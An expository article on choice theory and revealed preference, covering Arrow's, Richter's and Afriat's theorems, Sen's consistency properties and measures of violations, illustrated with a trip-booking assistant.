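# Rational preference orderings derived from choices, and their use for artificial agents

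## What a preference ordering is and what it has to do with choice

A preference ordering is a ranking, with ties allowed, of the things an agent could choose. Choice theory, a part of economics and decision theory, covers which patterns of choice fit a single ranking and how an observer can infer that ranking from the choices. Economists and political scientists developed the theory with shoppers and voters in mind. It is now also relevant to artificial agents, which make choices themselves and often have to infer people's preferences from their choices.

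Suppose a software assistant books Ines's trips from Paris to Milan. The *alternatives* are a flight, a train and an overnight coach. Some may be sold out on a given date, and those still on sale make up the *menu*. A *choice function* specifies which alternative or alternatives the agent picks from each possible menu. Three alternatives make seven possible menus, including three with only one alternative. In general, *n* alternatives make 2ⁿ − 1 menus (Dean, 2015, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*), so twenty itineraries make more than a million.

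Letting the rule return several alternatives makes room for ties, but an observer can't see a tie directly, because Ines buys one ticket at a time. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) describes a diner who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. An observer could count three choices from one menu and infer that the diner likes the three dishes equally, or could count a single choice of a varied week, and the record of lunches fits both interpretations.

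### The relation "at least as good as"

A preference compares two things, so "Ines prefers the train" is incomplete without saying what she prefers it to. The theory starts from a single comparison, "x is at least as good as y", which economists write x ≽ y. Asking both whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x gives four possible results.

| Is the train at least as good as the flight? | Is the flight at least as good as the train? | Result |
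|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ines strictly prefers the train |
| No | Yes | Ines strictly prefers the flight |
| Yes | Yes | Ines is indifferent |
| No | No | Ines does not rank the two |

The relation is *complete* if the last row does not occur for any pair. It is *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. A preference ordering has both properties.

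Completeness fails if Ines prefers both the train and the flight to the coach but has no view on train against flight, perhaps because one takes most of a day and the other troubles her conscience. Having no view differs from being indifferent, which is itself a felt relation between the options. Border, offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, might have no feeling that relates the two at all. A small discount helps to distinguish the cases. If Ines were indifferent, taking five euros off the train fare would make her prefer the train, but if she cannot compare the two trips, the discount may still leave her without a preference. Such gaps do not always interfere with choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

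Transitivity can fail simply because a person ignores small differences but cares about larger ones. Suppose Ines is choosing between flights at 7:00, 7:10 and 7:20. She doesn't care about ten minutes of sleep, so she is indifferent between the first and second flights and between the second and third. But she does care about twenty minutes, so she strictly prefers the 7:20 to the 7:00. The classic example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Anyone can taste the difference between the first cup and the last, even though no one can tell neighbouring cups apart.

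Strict preferences can also form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the agent finds the two boxes' balls equally attractive in each of the other two colours. As with the three flights, the problem arises because indifference is not transitive. For example, the agent finds the red ball in box 2 as good as the one in box 3, and the one in box 3 as good as the one in box 1, yet prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2.

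These failures undermine the idea of picking the best option in different ways. When all three boxes are available, the agent strictly prefers some other box to each one. Ines cannot compare the train and the flight, so no trip is at least as good as everything on the menu, but nothing on the menu is better than either of those two. Border calls an option *greatest* if it is at least as good as everything on the menu, and *maximal* if nothing on the menu is better. For a complete and transitive relation, the greatest options are the same as the maximal ones, so "the best" has one meaning.

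These requirements constrain the form of a ranking but not which options it places higher. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Most people would find these choices mad. But they fit a complete and transitive ranking, so economists call them rational in their technical sense.

### From a ranking to numbers

A *utility function* gives each alternative a number, so that x's number is at least as high as y's exactly when x is at least as good as y. Dean states the standard result that, for a finite set of alternatives, such a function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive.

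The construction gives each alternative a score equal to the number of alternatives it is at least as good as, including itself. If Ines likes the train best and is indifferent between the flight and the coach, the train scores 3 and the others score 2 each. The scores always match the preference ordering. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's score cannot be lower. If x is strictly better, x counts towards its own score but not towards y's, so x scores at least one higher. Completeness ensures that Ines ranks every pair, so the scores never impose an order on a pair that she leaves open.

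The same count fails for the ornaments. Each box is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, although the agent is not indifferent between any two of them. No other scoring rule would work either. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any relation that numbers represent must also be complete and transitive.

Only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 2 represent the same ranking as 100, 1 and 1, or −5, −6 and −6, because any change that keeps higher numbers higher and ties tied preserves the ranking. Economists call this kind of utility *ordinal*. A 3 for the train and a 2 for the flight don't imply that Ines likes the train 1.5 times as much, and a gap of 99 doesn't indicate a stronger preference than a gap of 1. Assigning numbers whose differences are meaningful requires richer evidence,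 usually choices among gambles.

With infinitely many alternatives, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function can represent the ranking. Border's counterexample is a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options on one quantity and uses a second only to break exact ties. For example, an assistant might rank trips by arrival time and compare fares only when two trips arrive at the same instant, with time and money both varying continuously. If a utility function represented this ranking, the utilities of a cheap and an expensive trip at each arrival time would bound an interval, and the intervals for different times could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each instant would need its own fraction. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are too few fractions for this. A real ticket inventory is finite, so the counting method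 works there.

### Samuelson and observed choice

Before the twentieth century, economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure rather than just an ordering of options, and held that people made choices to get it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure this quantity, and argued that social scientists should make do with comparisons of better and worse. By the 1930s, the leading theory of the consumer relied only on which bundles of goods a person was indifferent between.

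Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought this retreat had not gone far enough. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, he argued that economists who distrusted introspection about utility had no better reason to trust it about indifference, and he complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases. If a consumer buys one batch of goods when a second batch would have cost no more at the same prices, the consumer has selected the first over the second. Samuelson postulated that a person who selects one batch over another in this sense does not also select the second over the first, a condition that economists now call the weak axiom. An observer can check it using only prices and quantities.

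Historians disagree about how much Samuelson wanted to remove from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his 1938 article as a proposal to define preference by choice and drop mental states, which economists have largely not followed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds this misleading because Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938 and did not want to rid economics of the concept. The technique of deriving preferences from choices does not depend on which account is right, but people still disagree about what a preference is.

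### Two readings of "preference"

The statement that Ines prefers the train to the flight can mean two things. On the mental reading, she has an attitude towards the two trips that, together with her beliefs about what is on sale, causes her to book the train. On the behavioural reading, the statement means only that she books the train, or would if asked, when both are on sale. Dietrich and List defend the mental reading in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), comparing preferences to electrons, which scientists take to be real although they cannot observe them directly. Most philosophers of decision theory agree with them, according to Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, but the behavioural reading remains common in economics.

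The two readings differ most when a person's choices are consistent but bad for him. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a person with clear desires who, because of some fault or a misguided rule of thumb, always chooses what he desires least. A ranking fits his choices perfectly, but it is the reverse of his own, so anyone who used it to look after him would make him miserable.

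A subtler problem is that an observer may be wrong about what the options are. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. An observer who assumes he compared the candidates will wrongly infer that he prefers the one he picked. Ines may likewise book whichever trip the assistant lists first. The log of her bookings will then look like a ranking of trips, even though she ranked only positions on a screen. In a milder example from Dean, a shopper buys one bottle from a large wine shop without looking at most of the shelves, so it is almost certainly not her favourite in the shop.

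Some preferences never show in choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both want to match, and both would rather match on *a*. Because each player's own move decides only whether they match, neither can choose between "both on *a*" and "both on *b*". No move therefore reveals that they prefer the first outcome, although that preference is the reason for calling it better.

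Defenders of the behavioural reading can grant part of this. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that an observer has to bring in beliefs, but only to settle which options the agent is choosing between. If Ines wrongly believes that the train has sold out, the observer should model her as choosing between the flight and the coach, and her preference can still be a pattern in her choices. That seems a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, but the observer still needs to know what Ines believed, which a booking log seldom records. Thoma (2023, *Reply to Hausman*) later argues that the mental states that explain a choice are often coarser and more partial than the preferences of decision theory. Ines may simply dislike early starts and like looking out of the window, in which case the complete ranking of trips is the theorist's construction.

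The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both readings. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. On that view, a person and a program could have preferences in the same sense, even though the person's choices come from neurons and the program's come from code.

Rubinstein and Salant also consider a chooser that is a robot, taking in a menu and putting out a choice. Whether its choices fit a ranking then has no mental meaning, but it still matters in practice, because if they do, the outcome does not depend on how somebody splits the task into steps. For example, a robot might pick the flight when it can choose among a flight, a train and a coach, but pick the train when only the flight and the train are on sale. If it is offered the coach first, to take or leave, and then the other two, it will leave the coach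 and end up on the train instead of the flight.

### Three uses for artificial agents

An ordering can serve, first, as a standard for the booking assistant's own conduct. The designers might require its bookings to fit some complete and transitive ranking, so that it books the same trip whether it searches all the carriers at once or one after another. Because this requirement is purely formal, an assistant that always books the trip with the highest commission for its maker meets it.

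The assistant can also try to learn Ines's own preference ordering from her past bookings, or by showing her two itineraries and asking which she would rather have. The mental reading is hard to avoid here, because Ines wants trips that suit her, and an assistant that accurately learned her habit of clicking on the top result would have learned the wrong thing. People also dispute whether even a correctly inferred ranking should determine what the assistant does.

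An ordering can also describe a model after training. Suppose the assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and nobody wrote a ranking of trips into it. A tester can give it a thousand menus without specifying a traveller, record its picks and check whether one ranking fits them. If one does, the tester can use it to predict further picks, and may discover that the model favours morning flights even though nobody asked it to. The behavioural reading is enough here because the tester doesn't need to decide whether the model has attitudes.

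These orderings can differ. The designers may have specified the cheapest fare first, Ines may care most about taking the train, and the model may favour morning flights. On a day when the cheapest trip is a morning flight, booking it fits the designers' ordering and the model's equally well.

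## From choices over every menu to a single ordering

If you know an agent's ranking, you can work out its choices, because it picks the best option from each menu, or any of the best if several tie. Choice theorists also work in the opposite direction, from choices to a ranking. Suppose an observer knows which trips Ines would choose from every possible menu, but nothing else about her. The observer wants to know whether any single ranking would produce all those choices and, if so, which one. Nobody has such a full record for a real traveller, but studying this case shows which menus matter and why.

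Because ties are possible, Ines's choice from a menu may include more than one trip. Border suggests that an experimenter in a laboratory could ask people to eliminate the options they have not chosen and treat the rest as chosen. Alva and Doğan (2021) mention in *Choice and Market Design* that the chooser may be indifferent among the options in the chosen set, or that the set may be a shortlist from which somebody picks later. The theorem that follows suits the indifference reading, but shortlists can behave differently.

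### What a choice reveals

If Ines chooses x from a menu that also contains y, her choices *directly reveal* x to be at least as good as y, written x R y. If she does not also choose y from that menu, her choices reveal x to be strictly better, written x S y. For example, if she chooses only the train from a menu of train, flight and coach, then train S flight and train S coach. Her choice from that menu does not reveal how the flight compares with the coach.

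So far, R and S only record what happened on particular menus. R might not be transitive, and S might even hold in both directions, with x chosen and y rejected on one menu and the reverse on another. The *weak axiom* rules out such reversals: if x R y, then never y S x. If Ines chooses the train when the flight is available, she never chooses the flight from a menu on which she rejects the train, though she may choose both. Border counts four ways of extending Samuelson's original condition to agents who can have ties. The version given here is the most common, and all four are equivalent if the agent always chooses exactly one option.

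Ines chose only the train from all three trips, so she must also choose only the train from {train, flight}. If she chose the flight, or was happy with either, then both train S flight and flight R train would hold.

### Larger and smaller menus

Two simpler conditions compare a menu with a smaller one inside it. *Contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen called property α, requires that if the agent chooses an option from the larger menu, it also chooses that option from the smaller one whenever the option is available there. Similarly, the tallest person in a city is also the tallest on her street. Sen's *property β* concerns ties. If the agent chooses both x and y from the smaller menu, and chooses one of them from the larger menu, it must choose the other there too. If two neighbours tie for tallest on their street and one of them is the tallest person in the city, so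 is the other.

Contraction consistency was in use before Sen labelled it. Herman Chernoff proposed it for statistical decisions, and John Nash used a version in his theory of bargaining under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Other writers use that name for a different condition about the odds of choosing one option over another.

If the observer knows the choices from every finite menu, and the agent always chooses something, α and β together are equivalent to the weak axiom. To see that the weak axiom implies α, suppose Ines chooses x from a large menu but not from a smaller part of that menu that still includes x. She must then choose some other option z from the smaller menu, so z S x. But z was also on the large menu when she chose x, so x R z, and the weak axiom does not allow both. For β, suppose she chooses both x and y from a small menu, but chooses y and rejects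 x when more options are added. The small menu gives x R y and the larger one gives y S x, which also violates the weak axiom.

Conversely, α and β together imply the weak axiom. Suppose Ines chooses x from menu A, which also contains y, and chooses y from menu B, which also contains x. By α, she chooses both x and y from the menu {x, y}. Since she chooses y from B, β then implies that she also chooses x from B, as the weak axiom requires.

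This argument fails if the observer has no choices from pairs. Suppose the observer sees only that Ines chooses the train from {train, flight, coach} and the flight from {train, flight, hire car}. Neither menu contains the other, so α and β both hold trivially, even though her choices violate the weak axiom.

When the agent always chooses exactly one option, β never applies, and contraction consistency alone is equivalent to the weak axiom (Tyson 2005, *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*). A tester can therefore check a booking assistant that buys one ticket at a time by removing trips it did not book and seeing whether its booking ever changes.

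### The ordering theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved the central result in 1959. Suppose the agent chooses something from every menu, and the observer sees its choices from every pair and every set of three options. Then the choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if a complete and transitive ordering explains them, meaning that on each menu the agent chooses exactly the options that are at least as good as everything else there. Sen showed in 1971 that several other conditions are equivalent to the weak axiom.

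Choices that follow an ordering satisfy the weak axiom. If Ines chooses x from a menu containing y, then x is at least as good as y. If she chooses y from another menu containing x, then y is at least as good as everything on that menu. By transitivity x is too, so she also chooses x from that menu and never rejects it in favour of y.

For the other direction, take R itself as the candidate ordering. Completeness comes from the pairs. Ines chooses something from {x, y}, and if it is x then x R y, while if it is y then y R x. (Each option also has to count as at least as good as itself, which menus with only one option ensure.)

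Transitivity comes from the sets of three. Suppose x R y and y R z, and consider what Ines chooses from {x, y, z}.

- If she chooses x, then x R z, because z was available.
- If she chooses y, she must choose x too. Rejecting x would mean y S x, which the weak axiom excludes because x R y.
- If she chooses z, she must choose y too, because y R z, and therefore also x.

She has to choose something, and in every case x is among her choices, so x R z.

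R also explains Ines's choices from every menu, including menus with more than three options, in that she chooses exactly the options that R ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. If she chooses x from a menu, then x R y for every y on it, by definition. Conversely, suppose that x R y for every y on the menu but she rejects x. Then she chooses some other option z, so z S x. But x R z, so this would violate the weak axiom.

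No other ordering would explain the same choices. Any ordering that explains them must place x at least as high as y exactly when Ines chooses x from {x, y}, so two such orderings agree on every pair. Twenty itineraries make more than a million menus but only 190 pairs, and if the weak axiom holds for all her choices, those from the 190 pairs determine what she chooses from every other menu.

The weak axiom might still fail on a larger menu even when the choices from pairs fit an ordering. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) describes a shopper who chooses apples over each of bananas, kiwis and dates, is happy with either bananas or kiwis, and chooses each of those over dates. These choices fit an ordering with apples at the top and dates at the bottom. Someone who had tested only pairs would predict that the shopper chooses only apples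 from all four fruits, but the shopper is happy with either apples or dates.

Economists have long disputed the assumption that an observer sees every pair and every triple. Shoppers choose among everything they can afford, and a shop rarely offers them exactly two or three baskets. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He, 2012) partly remedies this by replacing the pairs and triples with combinations of larger menus. Sen defended the assumption by asking why anyone would expect people to be consistent only over the menus that prices happen to create. Border thinks the answer depends on what the theorem is used for. A theorem that needs every pair is of little use for testing a record of purchases, but it can still help people judge whether a procedure for making choices is reasonable, because they can imagine applying the procedure to any menu. The objection is also weaker for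 software, because a tester can generate whatever menus the theorem needs.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose an agent chooses x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. Rubinstein and Salant's robot does this when it picks the flight from three trips but the train once the coach is gone. Choosing the flight from all three reveals that it is at least as good as the train, while choosing the train from the pair reveals that the train is strictly better. No relation can explain both choices, even one that is incomplete or has cycles, because any relation that explains the first must make the flight at least as good as the train, and the robot would then also choose the flight from the pair, perhaps along with the train.

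Choices can also fail to fit an ordering because they form a cycle. Suppose the observer sees only the three pairs, and Ines chooses the train over the flight, the flight over the coach, and the coach over the train. A relation that makes the chosen trip in each pair better than the other rationalizes these choices, but no ordering does, because transitivity would place the train above the coach. The choices still satisfy the weak axiom, since no two trips appear together on more than one menu.

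The axiom holds only because nobody has asked Ines to choose from all three trips, since any answer would violate it. If she chose the train, for example, she would be choosing it with the coach available, although she rejected it for the coach when only those two were on sale. She would also violate the axiom by choosing the flight or the coach, or by saying that any of the three would do. This is why the theorem requires choices from triples as well as pairs. The philosopher Hans Herzberger, whom Tyson quotes, called consistency that depends on such gaps "gerrymandered".

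### What weaker conditions deliver

Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, and Tyson both use two further conditions to describe intermediate cases, in which choices violate the weak axiom but still have a good deal of structure. *Expansion consistency*, Sen's property γ, requires that if the agent chooses x from each of two menus, it also chooses x from the two combined. *Aizerman's axiom* requires that removing rejected options from a menu never leads the agent to choose another option it had rejected. The following results hold for a finite set of alternatives when choices from every menu are known.

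| Conditions that the choices satisfy | What must exist |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency alone | A strict ordering whose top option is always among those the agent chooses |
| Contraction and expansion consistency | One relation that explains the choices and has no strict cycles |
| Contraction and expansion consistency, and Aizerman's axiom | One relation that explains the choices and has transitive strict preferences |
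| Contraction consistency and Aizerman's axiom | Several orderings such that the agent chooses whatever is best by at least one of them |
| Contraction consistency and property β | One complete, transitive ordering that explains the choices |

We can build the ordering in the top row by ranking first any one option that the agent chooses from the full set, then any one that it chooses from the remaining options, and so on. For any menu, the agent chose the menu's highest-ranked option from a set that contains the whole menu, so by contraction consistency it also chooses that option from the menu. But the agent may also choose other options from the menu, and this ordering does not predict which.

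In another of Schenone's examples, one preference relation explains every choice but is not an ordering. A holidaymaker chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either place when choosing between Brussels and Korea or between Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, the holidaymaker would accept Amsterdam or Korea. The holidaymaker always chooses the places to which no available alternative is preferred, but indifference is not transitive. Property β fails because Brussels and Korea are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only Korea remains acceptable when Amsterdam is added.

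Ines could produce the same pattern for two different reasons. She might be indifferent to ten minutes of sleep but not to twenty, and so reject only the 7:00 flight when the 7:00, 7:10 and 7:20 are all on sale. Or she might prefer a cheaper train ticket to a more expensive one but be unable to compare the flight with the train at either fare, and so reject only the more expensive ticket. The 7:10 flight plays the same part in the first case as the flight does in the second, so we cannot tell from her choices whether she is indifferent or has no view. The general reason, which Stewart gives, is that if a relation leaves pairs unranked but has no strict cycles, treating every unranked pair as a tie yields a complete relation that explains exactly the same choices.

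The weak axiom ensures that choices from pairs form an ordering and that this ordering explains the choices from larger menus. The shopper's choices fail only on the larger menu, while the holidaymaker's fail only to form an ordering. A violation of the weak axiom alone does not show a tester which of these failures an assistant has, so Schenone splits the axiom into two conditions that can be checked separately. The first involves only pairs. If the agent chooses only x from {x, z}, and z is among its choices from {y, z}, then it must choose only x from {x, y}. The second requires that the agent choose x from a menu containing y exactly when it chooses x both from {x, y} and from that menu without y.

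### Choosing in stages

Charles Plott proposed a different requirement in 1973, *path independence*. If an agent chooses from each part of a menu and then chooses again from the options it kept, the result should be the same as if it had chosen from the whole menu at once, however the menu is divided. In symbols, C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) for all menus S and T, where C(S) is the set of options the agent chooses from S. An agent that chooses by an ordering always meets this requirement, because the best option overall is also the best in any part that contains it, so the agent keeps it for the final choice.

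Path independence does not guarantee an ordering, or even a relation that explains the choices. Suppose the assistant shortlists the fastest trip and the cheapest trip on the menu. The flight is the fastest and most expensive, the coach is the slowest and cheapest, and the train is in between on both. From any two trips, the assistant shortlists both, because one is faster and the other cheaper. From all three, it shortlists the flight and the coach but not the train.

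This shortlist does not depend on how the search proceeds. If the assistant compares the train with the coach first, it keeps both, then drops the train once the flight appears. Still, no relation can explain the shortlists. The train is shortlisted when paired with either the flight or the coach, so any relation that explained these choices would rank the train at least as high as each alternative. The train would then have to be shortlisted when all three are on sale, but it is not. The choices therefore fail expansion consistency. Border gives the same counterexample with letters in place of trips.

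The lists do fit two orderings, one by speed and one by fare, with the assistant keeping every option that is best by at least one of them. Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski proved in 1981 that choices are path independent exactly when some set of orderings explains them in this way (the fourth row of the table). The orderings could represent one person's conflicting aims or several people's preferences.

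Such rules have practical uses even where nobody has a preference. In some cities, a central algorithm assigns pupils to schools by rejecting applicants in rounds, and Alva and Doğan explain that it relies on those rejections being final. Contraction consistency makes them final, because if a rule rejects an applicant from a pool, it still rejects that applicant when others join the pool. A city can therefore pick a rule that suits its aims without first ranking the pupils for each school. Choosing several pupils here means admitting all of them, not declaring a tie or making a shortlist.

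If an agent's choices are path independent and it must pick a single option every time, those choices have to fit an ordering. This follows from the theorem, because path independence implies contraction consistency, which for single picks is equivalent to the weak axiom. So if designers want the assistant to book exactly one trip, and the same one however it splits up the search, its bookings have to fit a ranking. This is one of the better practical arguments for using an ordering as a standard, since it relies only on the inconvenience of bookings that depend on search order.

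### The technical meaning of "rational"

Border calls choices rational if some relation explains them, and many economists reserve the word for choices that fit an ordering. Both uses are much narrower than the everyday one, and Border considers the term unfortunate. In his example, a person who fears odd numbers takes $2 over $1,001. This person passes every test above, since removing an unchosen sum never changes what they take. The definition ignores motives, so the fear does not count against the choices. An agent that would accept anything on any menu also passes, with an ordering that ranks all alternatives equally.

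Sensible choices can fail the same tests. Schenone cites Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's example of a diner who orders chicken when the only other dish is steak tartare, but orders the steak tartare when frogs' legs are also on the menu. The diner takes the frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen, where raw beef is worth the risk. These choices violate contraction consistency, even though the diner is making good use of information. An observer could remove the violation by treating "steak tartare in a good restaurant" as a separate alternative. But if observers can redescribe the options after every surprise, they can make any choices look consistent, so the test is informative only if they fix the descriptions in advance.

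An agent can have a complete ranking of its options and still make choices that no relation explains. Tyson builds on Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In Tyson's example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. When the agent faces all four, it notices only that the option worth 0 is clearly poor, and it accepts the other three. Without the poor option, the problem is simpler, so the agent sees that the option worth 3 is better than the other two and accepts only that one. No relation can explain why the options worth 1 and 2 are acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one, even though the agent's ranking is the same for both.

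## From a limited record of choices to an ordering

Arrow's theorem requires Ines's choices from every pair and every triple of trips, but a real booking log covers only the menus that came up. Such a log can satisfy the weak axiom even though no ordering fits it. This happened with Ines's cycle of train, flight and coach when she was never offered all three together. The axiom only rules out conflicts between two menus, and her inconsistency takes three menus to produce.

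### Following chains of choices

Any ordering that explains Ines's choices must also be consistent with chains of them. If she chose the train when the flight was available, and the flight when the coach was available, the ordering must rank the train at least as high as the coach, even if those two were never available together.

The *strong axiom*, proposed by the economist Hendrik Houthakker in 1950, applies to an agent that picks exactly one option from each menu. It requires that no chain of choices leads back to its starting option. Marcel Richter's *congruence axiom* of 1966 also covers agents that accept several options. As before, x R y means that the agent chose x when y was available, and x S y means that it also rejected y. The congruence axiom rules out any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ that ends with xₖ S x₁. A cycle of ties is therefore allowed, but a cycle that includes a rejection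 is not. The weak axiom is the same condition for chains of two options.

Richter proved that choices satisfy the congruence axiom if and only if a complete and transitive ordering explains them exactly. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Richter's holds for any collection of menus, however small. But it assumes that the observer knows every option the agent would accept from each menu, as Nishimura, Ok and Quah point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2013).

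### Filling in the missing comparisons

Suppose Ines has faced only two menus. She chose the train over the flight on one, and the coach over the hire car on the other. These choices don't rank the train against the coach, so an observer who wants a full ordering has to add a comparison. The observer can place the coach above the train, and therefore also above the flight. This could cause a contradiction only if a chain of her choices already ranked the train above the coach, in which case the observer would not need to add a comparison. The observer can repeat this step until every pair is ranked. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that a partial ranking always has such a completion, even with infinitely many alternatives.

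The completed ordering still explains every choice in the log. If Ines chose x from a menu containing y, then x R y, so the ordering cannot rank y above x. If it ranks them equally, a chain must also lead from y back to x, because the completion keeps all the strict rankings in the log. The congruence axiom rules out such a chain if Ines rejected y, so she must have accepted y too.

Usually many completions fit. Even this small example has thirteen, six of them without ties. Three of those six put the train above the coach and three do the reverse, so if an assistant filled in the ranking and then booked the coach over the train, the preference would come from the assistant's procedure and not from Ines. It does follow from the log that the flight is never the best option when the train is on sale. Nishimura and colleagues show that, for a menu in the log, an observer can be certain that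 the best options include the ones the agent chose and any from which a chain leads to one of those. Whether anything else on the menu is equally good depends on the completion.

### Purchases at given prices

A shop's receipts contain less information than Richter's theorem needs, because they don't show ties, meaning other options the shopper liked just as much. An ordering that ranks everything equally therefore fits any set of receipts, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. To get a test that someone could fail, economists assume that some small change, such as adding a little more of one good, would always improve a bundle of goods.

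This assumption lets us infer strict preferences from costs. Suppose Ines bought bundle x when bundle y would have cost less. She could also have afforded a bundle close to y but slightly better. She chose x over that as well, so x must be strictly better than y. If y would have cost the same as x, she might be indifferent between them. The *generalized axiom*, often called GARP, states that no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict one.

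In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function explains them. He also showed how to construct one. Let xᵗ be the bundle that the consumer bought on occasion t, and pᵗ the prices. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom exactly when there are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

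uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle from occasion t, and λᵗ is roughly the utility of an extra euro on that occasion. The term pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices on occasion t. So the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most this extra cost multiplied by λᵗ.

The prices and quantities are known, so these *Afriat inequalities* are linear in the unknown u's and λ's. With T purchases there are 2T unknowns and T(T − 1) inequalities, and a standard linear programming routine either finds a solution or shows that none exists. A computer can also check the axiom directly by making a table of which bundles were affordable at each purchase, adding the comparisons that follow by chains, and looking for a strict comparison in the opposite direction to any of these.

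A solution to the inequalities immediately gives a utility function:

U(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

Any bundle that cost no more than xᵗ on occasion t scores at most uᵗ, and the inequalities ensure that xᵗ scores uᵗ. Each purchase therefore scores at least as high as anything else the consumer could afford. The function is continuous, increases with every good and is concave. Concavity implies that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. A finite set of purchases can therefore never show that a consumer has a utility function but not one with these properties. Many other functions usually fit the same purchases.

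The theorem assumes that people can buy goods in any quantity, but some goods, such as train tickets, are sold only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between two such goods. She buys one unit of the first when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when they are 2 and 3. Both times she buys the more expensive good, which violates the generalized axiom. But a shopper who only wants as many items as possible could make the same choices, because a budget of 3 is never enough for two items. If she could spend the change from the cheaper item on something divisible, buying the more expensive one would be wasteful and the axiom would apply again.

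### Measuring the size of a violation

Suppose Ines buys coffee and nuts by weight. When coffee costs €1 a unit and nuts cost €2, she buys 2 units of coffee and 4 of nuts. When coffee costs €2 and nuts cost €1, she buys 4 units of coffee and 2 of nuts. She spends €10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost only €8. Each purchase therefore implies that the bundle she bought is strictly better than the other.

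The Afriat inequalities for these purchases are u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ², where the superscripts number the purchases. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λ's are positive. The purchases also violate the weak axiom, which is equivalent to the generalized axiom when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, longer cycles can violate the generalized axiom even when the weak axiom holds.

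Economists have several ways to measure how serious such a violation is. To calculate Afriat's *efficiency index*, they shrink every budget by the same factor before making comparisons. At a factor of 0.9, for example, a purchase counts as better than another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most €9. Both of Ines's comparisons remain strict until the factor falls to 0.8, when each alternative costs exactly as much as the reduced budget. The cycle then no longer contains a strict comparison, so her index is 0.8. For a longer record, a computer can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors.

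The *money pump index* measures the share of an agent's spending that a trader could extract. A trader who knew Ines's habits could buy each bundle for €8 at the prices where she buys the other one, then sell it to her for €10 at the prices where she wants it. The trader would make €4 from the €20 she spends, so her index is 0.2. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed the index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They treat the trader as fictional, and whether anyone could really exploit such an agent is a separate question. They applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated the generalized axiom, but the typical violation was worth only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of that size.

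A simpler measure is the *largest consistent subset*, the greatest number of purchases that satisfy the axiom together. For Ines, that number is one out of two. This measure can discard a purchase over a violation worth only a few cents, and finding the largest subset may take a lot of computation. The money pump index can also be hard to compute when a record contains many cycles. Twenty-six purchases could form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, and Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that the mean and median over all violations are hard to compute for large datasets.

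The measures can disagree widely. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the comparisons are exact ties in cost. Even the slightest cut in the budgets removes those two comparisons and breaks the cycle, so the efficiency index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. But if the free parameter in their example is 0.1, the trader could extract 0.99 of the 1.20 spent.

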